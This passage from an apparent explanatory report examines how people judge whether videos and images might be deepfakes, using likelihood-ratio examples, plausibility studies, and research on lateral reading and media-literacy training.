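This does not directly contradict Schiff and colleagues, who compared a denial with silence when they tested video. An apology confirms the footage, so part of the gap between denying and apologizing is the damage done by confessing. Only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from participants believing the video was fake. The participants were also mostly students judging foreign politicians they didn't know, which probably made them easier to sway than voters at home.

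Doubt may also depend on who is in the video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. People who say they doubt everything may mainly doubt what they don't want to believe.

In court, claiming that a recording is fake can have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject the claim, presumably because the prosecution must spend time showing that the recording is genuine. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander at an international criminal trial who answers a video of an unlawful order by saying that the voice is a clone.

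Vague claims are especially hard to check. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. According to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), he did not say which images he meant. Fakes may well have been circulating, but nobody could look up the images he was referring to, and such a remark can also cast doubt on genuine footage.

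### When caution is reasonable

The best argument for doubting by default is that fakes may now be common. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports that Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake.

The table counts the mistakes that three viewers would make on 1,000 clips. The trusting viewer from earlier accepts 80% of real clips and 50% of fakes, the wary one accepts 50% of real clips and 20% of fakes, and a third rejects everything.

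| Fakes among 1,000 clips | Mistakes by the trusting viewer | Mistakes by the wary viewer | Mistakes by the viewer who rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 215 | 485 | 950 |
| 500 | 350 | 350 | 500 |
| 800 | 440 | 260 | 200 |

If one clip in twenty is fake, the wary viewer makes more than twice as many mistakes as the trusting one. Tulin and colleagues use this argument against general suspicion, since most of the news an average person sees is accurate. At Farid's estimate of the share of fakes, the two viewers do equally well, and where fakes are more common than that, the wary viewer makes fewer mistakes. The share presumably differs greatly between a local newspaper's website and a feed of anonymous videos, so no single level of doubt suits both.

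Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the viewer of the hospital video thinks spreading a false accusation is three times as bad as failing to pass on a true one. Sharing the video then makes sense only if the odds that the incident happened are better than 3 to 1, or 75%, so at 43% the viewer should not share it.

When wrongly dismissing a clip would do much more harm than wrongly believing it, acting on the clip can be the better choice even if it is probably fake. Suppose someone living in a valley receives a clip of floodwater coming down from upstream. Leaving for higher ground wastes an afternoon if the clip is fake, but staying could be fatal if it is real. If staying through a real flood is 50 times as bad as leaving for a fake one, the person should leave even if the chance of a flood is only 2%.

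### Suspending judgment and concluding "fake"

In both examples, the viewer can decide what to do without deciding whether the video is real. Someone who suspends judgment leaves that question open, unlike someone who concludes the video is fake. Neither believes or shares the video, so they look the same from the outside, but they respond differently to new evidence.

Suppose the viewer of the hospital video then finds the reporter's interview from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 30. A viewer who had left the question open goes from 43% to 96%. One who had decided the whole thing was a hoax, and put the chance that it was real at 1%, only reaches 23%. At 0%, no evidence would matter, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Someone who has already concluded that the video is fake also has little reason to look for the interview.

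A general warning about deepfakes should at most make people less sure about a particular clip, because it gives no information about that clip. Ternovski and colleagues asked participants whether a video was a deepfake and recorded how many agreed, disagreed or did neither.

| Clip | Disagreed | Neither | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor, no notice | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor, with notice | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
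| Real Romney clip, no notice | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Real Romney clip, with notice | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

The warning made some people undecided about the actor's video, but the share who called it a deepfake grew by more than the undecided share. With the Romney clip, the undecided share shrank, and the share who called the real video fake rose by about ten points. "Neither" is an imperfect measure of suspended judgment, since people who don't care also choose it. Still, the warning mostly led people to conclusions that it gave them no good reason to draw.

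Correctly concluding that something is fake also protects people less than they might expect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

Suspending judgment benefits a guilty politician if nobody goes on to check. In one text experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked people whether a politician had really made a reported remark. When the politician didn't respond to the report, 44% believed it, compared with about 35% when the politician called it misinformation. More people also gave the middle answer after the misinformation claim. In another of their text experiments, the claim raised support for the politician by only 0.08 standard deviations, and that gain disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check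 rejecting the claim.

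## Judging whether the event is plausible

A viewer who can't tell from the file whether a clip is genuine can still ask whether the event it shows is likely to have happened. Many people do this unprompted, and about a fifth of comments on r/RealOrAI relied on whether the scene made sense. In the hospital example, the viewer's starting probability of 20% came from this judgment.

### Three ways a story can seem likely

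The *Codebook for the Evaluation of Online Information by Adolescents*, developed by researchers in Italy, distinguishes three kinds of plausibility judgment among the reasons teenagers gave for believing or rejecting social media posts. Internal coherence means that the parts of the story are consistent with one another. General plausibility means that the story fits common sense, as when someone writes "this seems realistic". Specific plausibility means that it fits what the person already knows about the topic from experience or school.

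Someone watching the hospital clip might judge it coherent because the politician's outburst follows naturally from the nurse's interruption. They might also know from common sense that politicians sometimes lose their temper. A viewer with specific knowledge of the ward might notice that the nurse is wearing blue, when nurses there wear green.

Better rendering doesn't weaken any of these judgments, because a more convincing video of a president resigning doesn't make the resignation more likely. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment from autumn 2020 in which Barari and colleagues asked Americans to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. When a fake showed Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election, 89% of viewers recognised it, but only 21% recognised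 a fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan.

The Clinton clip fooled people because its makers chose something she might well have said. Any forger can do the same, because forgers share their audience's common sense. Inventing a coherent story is easy, perhaps easier than reporting a real event, which tends to have loose ends. Specific knowledge is harder to match, since someone in the audience may know the ward, the politician or the subject better than the forger does.

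The fakes in that experiment differed in quality as well as content. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) kept the quality constant. A specialist made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, from the same real footage. In the plausible one, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, as she had in real life. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised the opposing one. In July 2022, 601 Americans each watched one of these videos or a genuine one and wrote down their thoughts, with no hint that it might be fake. Of those who saw the plausible deepfake, 69.6% accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one.

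Implausible words also changed what people thought they saw. When explaining their doubts, viewers mentioned artificial-looking footage 41.8% of the time for the implausible versions and 15.6% for the plausible one. Some of them had probably noticed that the speech was out of character and then looked for visual faults. When something felt wrong about the plausible version, viewers tended to doubt Pelosi's sincerity instead of the video, so a slight mismatch damaged her reputation without exposing the fake. One wrote that she looked "like she was saying this under duress".

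*They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024) reports a similar pattern among 829 people, some of whom saw or read a speech that the researchers had rewritten as radical right-wing populism. Participants were more likely to doubt the speech because of its distance from reality than because of technical glitches, but they still struggled to tell the deepfake from a related authentic video.

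### The same video for a likely and an unlikely event

Once fakes were common, the video of the politician shouting at the nurse had a likelihood ratio of 3 and left the viewer about 43% sure that the shouting happened. Suppose an equally convincing video shows the politician punching the nurse. Politicians hardly ever do this, so before watching, the viewer gives the rumour odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 99, a probability of just under 3%.

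The table shows this calculation for 1,000 rumours of each kind, assuming, as before, that a video appears for 90% of true rumours and 30% of false ones.

| | Shouting at the nurse | Punching the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 99 |
| True rumours with a video | 180 | 9 |
| False rumours with a video | 240 | 297 |
| Chance that a rumour with a video is true | 43% | 3% |

The viewer is right to disbelieve the punching video. It would need a likelihood ratio of 99 just to reach even odds, so absurd fakes fail however well made they are. But nine of the 306 punching rumours with a video are true, and the viewer disbelieves those too. Events often make the news because they are unusual, so a person who relies on plausibility alone will regularly reject real footage of them.

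A viewer who puts the probability at 3% and suspends judgment can recover from this. An independent report with a likelihood ratio of 30 would raise the probability to about 48%, and a second such report to about 96%.

The table also assumes that people fabricate videos equally often for both sorts of rumour, but someone who wants to deceive will prefer the believable one. If 60% of false shouting rumours acquired a video and only 5% of false punching rumours did, the likelihood ratios would be 1.5 for shouting and 18 for punching, and the probabilities would be 27% and 15%. The shouting video would still be more likely to be true, but by much less than before. Judging plausibility protects least against stories that are both easy to believe and useful to somebody.

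Some unbelievable fakes are not meant to deceive. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* distinguishes "foefakes", which mock opponents with openly fictitious scenes, from "glowfakes", which might show a candidate in a plausible but invented heroic situation. Viewers who have learned from foefakes that political fakes are ridiculous are badly prepared for glowfakes.

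### Students who went by what sounded right

*Trust, Deference, and Doubt* (Ghiara, Floris and colleagues, 2026) describes the classroom study that produced the Italian codebook. In the study, 130 high school students judged Instagram-style posts about science and wrote down their reasons. The researchers sorted these into lateral reading, plausibility and cues, meaning surface signs such as a professional tone, a familiar outlet or the presence of a picture. Lateral reading was a broad category that included claim search.

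Lateral reading was the students' most common approach and was associated with more accurate judgments, although the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by plausibility often led students to the wrong answer. They relied on cues in only about one case in ten.

The choice of posts may explain part of this. One true post was about researchers turning dead spiders into working actuators (devices that move or grip things), and another was about an HIV infection in a laboratory. The false posts included a claim that dark chocolate helps people lose weight. Common sense misleads readers when true posts sound stranger than false ones, so judging by plausibility might have worked better if the false posts had been sillier. The mixture is realistic, though, since pseudoscience spreads partly because it sounds right.

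Over 60% of students searched outside the post, but the researchers judged only half of the searches effective, which required both a correct verdict and relevant evidence. According to *Spontaneous Sourcing Strategies and Heuristics in Adolescents’ Evaluation of Online Information*, 40% of students changed at least one judgment, and most of the changes were improvements. A first impression of plausibility therefore does less harm if the person is willing to revise it. None of this research tested synthetic video, so it is only an inference that students would handle a realistic clip the same way.

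### Pictures that make a story easier to believe

A picture can make a story seem more plausible before the viewer has considered whether it is. *Correlations Among High School Students' Beliefs about Conspiracy, Authoritarianism, and Scientific Literacy* describes a Stanford task in which high school students saw a post about Fukushima that included a photograph. Nearly 40% argued that the post provided strong evidence because it had a picture.

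Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) studied this with AI images in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They wrote a false headline to fit each of 20 photorealistic Midjourney images, then added 20 true headlines with real photographs. The headlines covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. A group of 212 Americans rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They then rated how much they believed each headline, from 0 to 10.

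Each extra point in a picture's realism rating was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point for evidential strength with 0.29 points more. A picture rated 8 for realism would therefore be associated with about 1.8 points more belief than one rated 3. That is large compared with the 0.67-point gap between average belief in true headlines (4.81) and false ones (4.14). How surprising people found the picture made no difference once the other two ratings were taken into account.

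These are associations, and causation may partly run the other way. People who already believed a headline could have rated its picture as more realistic, and the researchers did not shuffle the pictures between headlines. Still, the result is consistent with viewers confusing a vivid depiction with a likely event. Perfect generators would give every false headline a realistic picture.

The experiment gave slight evidence that closer thought helps. Another 150 people, who rated the headlines without rating the pictures first, believed the false headlines slightly more than those who had rated the pictures (4.41 against 4.14). Belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups, so rating the pictures seems to have helped people tell true headlines from false ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of asking how realistic a picture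 is from the effect of asking how much it supports the claim. Only the second question would remain useful with perfect fakes, because viewers can still ask it when a picture has no faults.

A viewer could also estimate how likely an event is from a one-sentence description before watching the clip. That would keep the realism of the footage from influencing the estimate, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this method.

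### Political speeches with and without the voice and face

Most experiments don't separate an event's plausibility from what people see and hear. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) separated them in experiments with 2,215 recruited participants between 2021 and 2023. The experiments presented short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some fabricated, as transcripts, sound recordings or videos. People who read a transcript could judge it only by its content.

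| Form of the speech | Accuracy in 2021, fakes voiced by actors | Accuracy in 2023, fakes voiced by software |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

At the time, people recognised fabricated speeches more easily when they could see and hear the speaker, contrary to the fear that they would believe whatever they saw. But that advantage came from faults in the voice and lip movements, and the software voices of 2023 had probably reduced it. The comparison between the years is imperfect, because the 2021 participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the answer after each one, while the 2023 participants did not.

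The transcript figures are more relevant to perfect fakes, since a flawless voice and face would remove any clues the recording gave beyond the words. They suggest that people judging by content alone would do little better than guessing. Among the 41,313 people who found the 2021 experiment online on their own, accuracy on transcripts was only 43%.

However, the experiment made plausibility an unusually weak cue. The researchers balanced the speeches between ones that matched the president's known political views and ones that clashed with them, so knowing what Trump or Biden usually said was presumably of little use. That knowledge could help more against real forgeries, which may show politicians saying out-of-character things more often than politicians actually say them.

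In a 2023 experiment, the real video that participants most often mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama, unaware that the microphone was on, talking to the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev. The fake that fooled the most people showed Donald Trump saying, in a software-generated voice, that he had phenomenal respect for women.

Content alone also rarely makes people suspicious when nobody has asked them about fakes. In the last experiment, 200 people wrote whatever came to mind about each speech. They voiced suspicion about 7.3% of fabricated transcripts and 4.8% of real ones, compared with 32.4% of deepfake videos with sound and about 6% of real videos.

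Groh and colleagues also varied the share of fakes without telling participants. People who saw 16 fakes among 20 speeches called speeches fake less often than people who saw four. They apparently didn't raise their estimate of how common fakes were as they saw more of them, which is understandable because they learned the answers only at the end.

### Party loyalty and what seems likely

Opinions about a politician affect which events seem plausible. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, 50% of Republicans believed that real footage of Obama and the Russian president was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to accept a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, by 81% to 58%. About 63% of the participants in Groh and colleagues' 2023 experiment leaned Democratic, which may help explain why so many of them also rejected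 the Obama recording.

Such gaps alone don't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because people who have followed a politician for years may reasonably start from different prior odds than people who haven't. The judgment is biased when those odds come from loyalty rather than evidence, or when myside bias leads people to accept welcome clips on weaker evidence. The survey figures don't show which explanation applies, but both lead partisans to reject genuine footage.

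Hameleers and colleagues, by contrast, found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to accept the Pelosi videos. Participants rejected a video out of dislike for Pelosi in only 4.1% of responses, and weighed whether it was accurate in 36.2%. The results probably differ because party loyalty matters more for real footage than for fakes. Barari and colleagues also found that partisans disagreed more about the authentic videos than about the deepfakes.

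*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* found a similar pattern for still images. In this experiment, 1,800 people judged political pictures from social media, half of them AI-generated. They recognised 81.81% of the AI images but only 64.14% of the authentic photographs, and often misjudged authentic ones that conflicted with their party's views. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinion, did better on both kinds of image. Knowledge of generative AI helped mainly with the synthetic ones.

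These errors would matter more where fakes are rarer than in the experiment. Synthetic imagery made up about 5.6% of the material that *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examined on three platforms. In a set of 1,000 images with that share, viewers as accurate as those in the experiment would call 46 of the 56 synthetic images AI-generated, along with about 339 of the 944 real ones. Nearly nine in ten of the images they called AI-generated would therefore be real. People may be less suspicious outside an experiment, though, and the share of synthetic images has probably risen since 2025.

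### Details that a forger has to get right

The best plausibility judgments compare a clip with checkable facts, such as the date, the location, the weather that day, or where the person was at the time. The experiments above did not test these comparisons, so the argument for them relies on likelihood ratios.

Suppose the clip shows the politician shouting at the nurse outside the hospital on a dry pavement, and the viewer lives nearby and remembers heavy rain all that afternoon. If the incident happened as shown, the chance of a dry pavement is, say, 2%, allowing for a mistaken memory. A forger who gave no thought to the weather might show a dry pavement half the time. Dividing 2% by 50% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.04, which lowers the viewer's probability that the clip is genuine from 43% to about 3%. If the pavement is wet, the ratio is 98% divided by 50%, or about 2, and the probability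 rises only to about 60%.

A contradiction is therefore much stronger evidence than a match. A match is also easy to arrange, because the forger can look up the weather. If 95% of forgers got the weather right, a wet pavement would have a ratio of about 1.03, which is almost no evidence that the clip is real. Contradictions would also be rarer, but any that appeared would still count against the clip.

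It is harder to make a forgery fit a person's known whereabouts. If the politician was on live television in another city at the stated time, the incident can't have happened then, however real the video looks. The forger's best option is to choose a time when nobody knows where the politician was, or to leave the time out. Viewers usually know less about where private individuals have been, so this check works best for public figures and people the viewer knows personally.

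Remembering that it rained is a plausibility judgment, while looking up the weather record brings in external evidence. People who remember the weather often go on to check the record, which is more reliable. A contradiction shows that the claim about the clip is wrong, but it doesn't show that AI made the clip. The red lights at RAF Lakenheath are an example.

Some clips give the viewer nothing to check. A viewer can't compare an undated video of a politician shouting in an unidentified corridor with weather records, a map or the politician's diary. The lack of contradictions is no evidence that the video is real, because a forger could easily have left out the date and location on purpose.

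## Lateral reading: checking the source from outside

Even a clip with no date or identifiable location reaches people through some account or website, and they can look up that source on other sites. Researchers first described this habit, lateral reading, as a way of judging websites, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from websites and ordinary news posts.

### One unfamiliar website, step by step

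Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, recorded the screens of fact-checkers, historians and students who judged live websites while saying aloud what they were thinking. One of the pages was an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, it would face higher food prices and fewer jobs. The article linked to the New York Times, and the site looked professional. A fact-checker whom the researchers call Checker A dealt with it like this:

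1. She stopped reading after six seconds and clicked on "About", where she learned that the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab, skimmed its description of itself as a non-profit research organisation, and called it "profoundly not helpful".
3. About half a minute in, she opened another tab and searched for the institute's name.
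4. She read the short extracts under the search results before clicking on anything, skipped the first four results, and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations.
5. According to the entry, the institute was one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created. She followed a citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the page for the institute's name. A New York Times reporter had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office.
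6. A little over two minutes after starting, she decided that the institute was not a legitimate organisation. Only then did she go back to minimumwage.com.

The firm was Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Neither website mentioned the firm, so reading them closely would not have revealed the connection.

Researchers call the fourth step click restraint, which means scanning the search results before choosing one to open. It matters because site owners can push their own pages up the rankings. One historian in the study searched for minimumwage.com but typed the name as separate words without quotation marks, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" to the search didn't help, and she went back to the original site. According to Stanford News (2017), even the historians and students who left a page often clicked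 indiscriminately on high-ranking links.

Checker A judged the source without establishing whether the article's claims about Denmark were wrong, and a lobbyist can quote accurate prices. But she learned that the author had a financial interest in the conclusion, which is a good reason to look for the same figures elsewhere before relying on them.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In one task, ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University compared articles on school bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

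| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Share who found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The figures for how long people took to leave the page exclude two historians and nine students who never left it. Sixty per cent of the students thought the splinter group's site was the more reliable of the two, and half the historians wouldn't choose between them.

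The historians' scores are surprising because their work involves asking who wrote a document. Most of them looked for the answer on the page itself. Seven of the ten commented on the article's references, and several took these as a sign that they could trust it. Students praised the logo, the layout and the lack of advertisements. The College had chosen all of these features, so they showed only how it wanted to look.

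One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, read about the group elsewhere, and returned after a minute and twenty seconds. He then noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" in the article's summary and recognised it as an objection to programmes that protect gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known that from the article alone. Readers who use this method read a text closely only after learning about its publisher.

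The study had too few participants to separate the effect of the method from differences between the people who used it. The fact-checkers were younger than the historians on average, and they did this sort of work every day. However, two historians left the College's page within half a minute, much as the fact-checkers did, and both worked out that the group was ideological. This suggests that the method is a more likely explanation for the results than the profession. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites whose owners had something to hide, and an outside search is especially useful for those.

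### Teaching it in classrooms

The largest early test took place in the high schools of one American school district. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2021) compared 271 students who took six lessons of about an hour each over three months with 228 who took the usual government course. The regular teachers gave the lessons after some training.

In one lesson, the teacher first judged the Against Malaria Foundation's website by its appearance alone. Its ".com" address, plain design and prominent requests for money might make students suspicious. Groups of students then searched for the foundation and found that it was a respected charity with a high rating for cost-effectiveness. The next example was a Twitter post by Joseph Mercola, a physician with more than 280,000 followers. A search for his name turned up three warnings from the US Food and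 Drug Administration about illegal claims for his products. Practising on both a good source that looked poor and a poor source that looked good should help students tell the two apart instead of only making them more suspicious.

Students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that their scores doubled, but they still earned only half the possible points. Because of an earlier pilot with 441 students, the researchers had chosen to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

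Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested a similar course at an American university that admits almost anyone who applies. Over six class sessions and three online assignments, 136 students learned four "moves": look for trusted coverage, find the original, investigate the source, and start again if the search gets stuck. Another 94 students took the normal civics course. In week 10 of the semester, the students who had learned the moves were more likely than the others to read laterally and to judge online content correctly. Four instructors taught both kinds of class, so differences between teachers are unlikely to explain the result.

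Students who attempted more of the online assignments improved more, although keener students may have done more of them. The students who still did not read laterally had started the course with more trust in Wikipedia than those who did. The course recommended Wikipedia for looking up sources, so trusting it was evidently not enough to make students use it that way. Brodsky and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted.

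Two smaller studies recorded what students did as well as how they scored. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course and tested 87 students before and after, without a control group. Average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. In one task, students had to decide whether a climate website was trustworthy, and a search would reveal that fossil fuel companies had funded it. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 students consulted another site, and afterwards 67 did. Of those 67, 36 raised well-founded questions about the website, while 31 trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

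*Measuring what matters* reports the same problem among 109 school pupils. The share who tried to read laterally rose from 7% to 61% after five lessons, but some pupils learned that the oil company Exxon Mobil had funded a website about climate change and counted this in the site's favour. They had found the right fact but didn't know what it implied. So a trial can teach people to leave the page without improving their judgements nearly as much.

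### Advice in a pop-up, and payment for being right

Most people will never take a six-lesson course, but a social media company could show them a short tip. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, in *Advised or Paid Way to get it right*, tested such a tip in two online experiments with 5,387 British residents in 2021. Each participant rated the scientific validity of one Facebook-style post about climate change, the coronavirus or nutrition, and could leave the page to search. Some first saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading and click restraint. Others learned that a correct rating would double their £0.70 fee.

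In the first experiment, which included well-known sources, the three groups did about equally well. People judged the post correctly 78.2% of the time with no help, 78.1% with the pop-up and 80.1% with the payment. The second experiment used only sources that most participants didn't know and added a group with both the pop-up and the payment.

| Second experiment | Correct verdicts | Median time spent judging the post |
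|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Pop-up | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Payment | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Both | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

The pop-up led more people to use the two techniques than the payment did, but the payment improved accuracy more. The pop-up's accuracy gain of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. The pop-up had a small effect on a finer score that also reflected participants' confidence in each rating, but that effect became statistically borderline (p = .052) when Panizza and colleagues allowed for differences between posts.

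Most people ignored the advice moments after reading it. Among those who saw the pop-up in the first experiment, 20% used both techniques when they didn't know the source, and 6.7% did when they trusted it. These figures are probably too high, because about one in five people in the control groups who said they had used the techniques had never left the page.

Trusting a familiar name is often sensible, since it saves time and established outlets are usually more careful. But the same habit can lead viewers to trust a synthetic clip that carries a broadcaster's logo. To catch the fake, they would have to check whether the clip is on the broadcaster's own site, and the 6.7% figure suggests that few people would.

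### What 64 studies show together

Fendt and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis combined 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants in total. Fourteen of the studies taught lateral reading. The others taught older approaches, such as questioning a document's author and comparing the document with others, as historians do. Half of the lessons and courses lasted 90 minutes or less.

The results use Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the taught and untaught groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If untaught students average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.42 means that taught students average 54.2.

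| Result | Hedges' g | Share of untaught people whom the average taught person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| All approaches | 0.42 | 66% |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 | 71% |
| All approaches, measured by how people searched | 0.51 | 69% |
| All approaches, measured by how well they judged credibility | 0.29 | 61% |

The last column is based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Credibility judgments matter most to someone deciding whether to believe a post, and they improved least. As in the classroom studies, people found it easier to learn to search than to learn to reach the right verdict. The 0.29 figure covers all the approaches, so it doesn't show how much lateral reading in particular improves credibility judgments.

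The average effect of 0.42 is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.49, but the effect of any single course is much less certain. A new study of this kind should usually find an effect between −0.33 and 1.17, the 95% prediction interval. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one new study in seven would find a negative effect, meaning that the taught group did worse than the control group. For lateral reading alone, the prediction interval is even wider, from −0.34 to 1.44, so a school that adopts a lateral-reading course can't count on the average gain.

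Lateral reading's lead over the other approaches is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.75, which includes the averages for all three alternatives (0.35, 0.41 and 0.42).

Researchers may also have been less likely to publish unsuccessful trials. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects lowered the overall figure to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues conclude that publication bias is unlikely, but one of their tests gives some reason to doubt this. Of the reported effects, 51% were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% of all the effects researchers had examined. A gap that large usually means that disappointing results are missing.

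### Looking outside compared with looking at the post

Much everyday advice tells people to look for warning signs in the post itself, such as unusual formatting. In an experiment with 1,336 participants, *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared this advice with teaching people to consult outside sources. Other groups received a general warning about misinformation or advice on correcting people who share it.

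Participants who learned to look for signs in the content became more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed false news less and true news more. They also used the skills more than the control group did.

The difference makes sense because looking for warning signs in a post can mostly just lower confidence. Their absence proves little, and even a true story may have clumsy formatting. An outside search can also raise confidence, for example by revealing that an unfamiliar outlet is a regional newspaper with a good reputation. The lesson on outside sources combined lateral reading with reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

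### Two large trials with little or no gain

In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues tested three kinds of lesson in 100 Italian classes in 2023 and analysed the answers of 2,288 students. In the lateral-reading lesson, students watched a video of about 21 minutes in which a researcher checked a report on polar bears, showing how to search for the source and scan the results. Other classes learned about biases in their own thinking or about common manipulation tactics. All students judged three Instagram-style posts about science on their phones. The control classes did this before watching anything, and the others did it after their lesson.

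None of the lessons made students significantly more accurate. Students who watched the lateral-reading video had 1.03 times the control group's odds of giving a more accurate rating, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.19. The true effect is therefore probably small, and it could be a gain or a loss.

Students who reported reading laterally scored better, and those who had watched the video were more likely to report it. However, too few students reported it to raise the average noticeably. Students who choose to search may also already be more careful, so their higher scores don't prove that searching helped. The same doubt applies to the smaller classroom study of 130 Italian students, in which lateral reading was associated with better judgments.

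The students were already very suspicious before any lesson. The control group judged 77% of the pseudoscientific posts invalid but accepted only 32% of the scientifically sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.27, little better than guessing. These students needed far more help accepting sound posts than rejecting bad ones. The lesson on manipulation tactics led students to reject more posts of both kinds, so they accepted even fewer of the sound ones.

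The lateral-reading lesson seemed to work better in small groups. Students in groups of fewer than 25 averaged 4.07 on a six-point accuracy scale, compared with 3.80 in larger groups. Martini and colleagues suspected that distractions and uneven engagement in classrooms had weakened the lessons. But students in small groups were no more likely to pass the attention checks or to read laterally, so it is unclear why group size mattered.

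*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports the most recent large trial, which tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to look up news outlets through lateral reading, and another learned to search for other coverage of a claim. Both groups became slightly better at discernment, but some of the gains were too small to tell apart from zero.

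Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed detectably from the control group. Discernment had improved in all the groups, so forgetting alone doesn't explain this. The control group may have learned from taking the test, or the news items in the second test may have been easier.

The training led both groups to search for information more, and the researchers found no sign that it backfired. On average, lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while the claim search increased trust in trustworthy ones. Teaching both methods might therefore reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, although the trial did not test the combination.

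### Why the gains shrink

A lesson's average effect depends on how many people take up the habit and how much it helps them. Suppose people judge 60% of posts correctly without searching and 80% when they search. If a lesson raises the share who search from 10% to 70%, average accuracy rises from 62% to 74%. If it raises the share only to 20%, accuracy rises only to 64%. In groups of about 550 students who each judge three posts, as in Italy, chance often produces a difference of two points. A lesson that helps everyone who takes up the habit can therefore appear to have no effect, even in a large trial.

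Uptake varied widely across the classroom studies. After four hours of lessons, most students in the nutrition course left the page, and the test question reminded them that they could open a new tab. Far fewer people took up the habit after a 21-minute video or an 11-second look at a pop-up. Lesson length is probably only part of the reason, because the meta-analysis found a modest difference between courses of several sessions (average effect 0.46) and single training sessions (0.38).

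The choice of test matters too. *Measuring what matters* points out that many studies show people screenshots or invented headlines, which they can judge only by their content. These tests can't detect whether anyone has learned to leave the page. Tests that use websites with secret corporate backers favor lateral reading, because one search often settles the question. The Italian posts were harder, since a student who looked up the page that had posted a claim might still not know whether the science was sound.

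Lateral reading also takes time. Participants in Panizza and colleagues' study typically spent about 33 seconds on a post when they weren't paid extra for a correct verdict. Checker A, an expert, needed just over two minutes to check one website. At her speed, someone who scrolls past 100 posts in an evening would need more than three hours to check all their sources. Lateral reading is practical only for the few posts a person is about to share or act on, and for those it is worth the time.

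### Whether people do it unprompted

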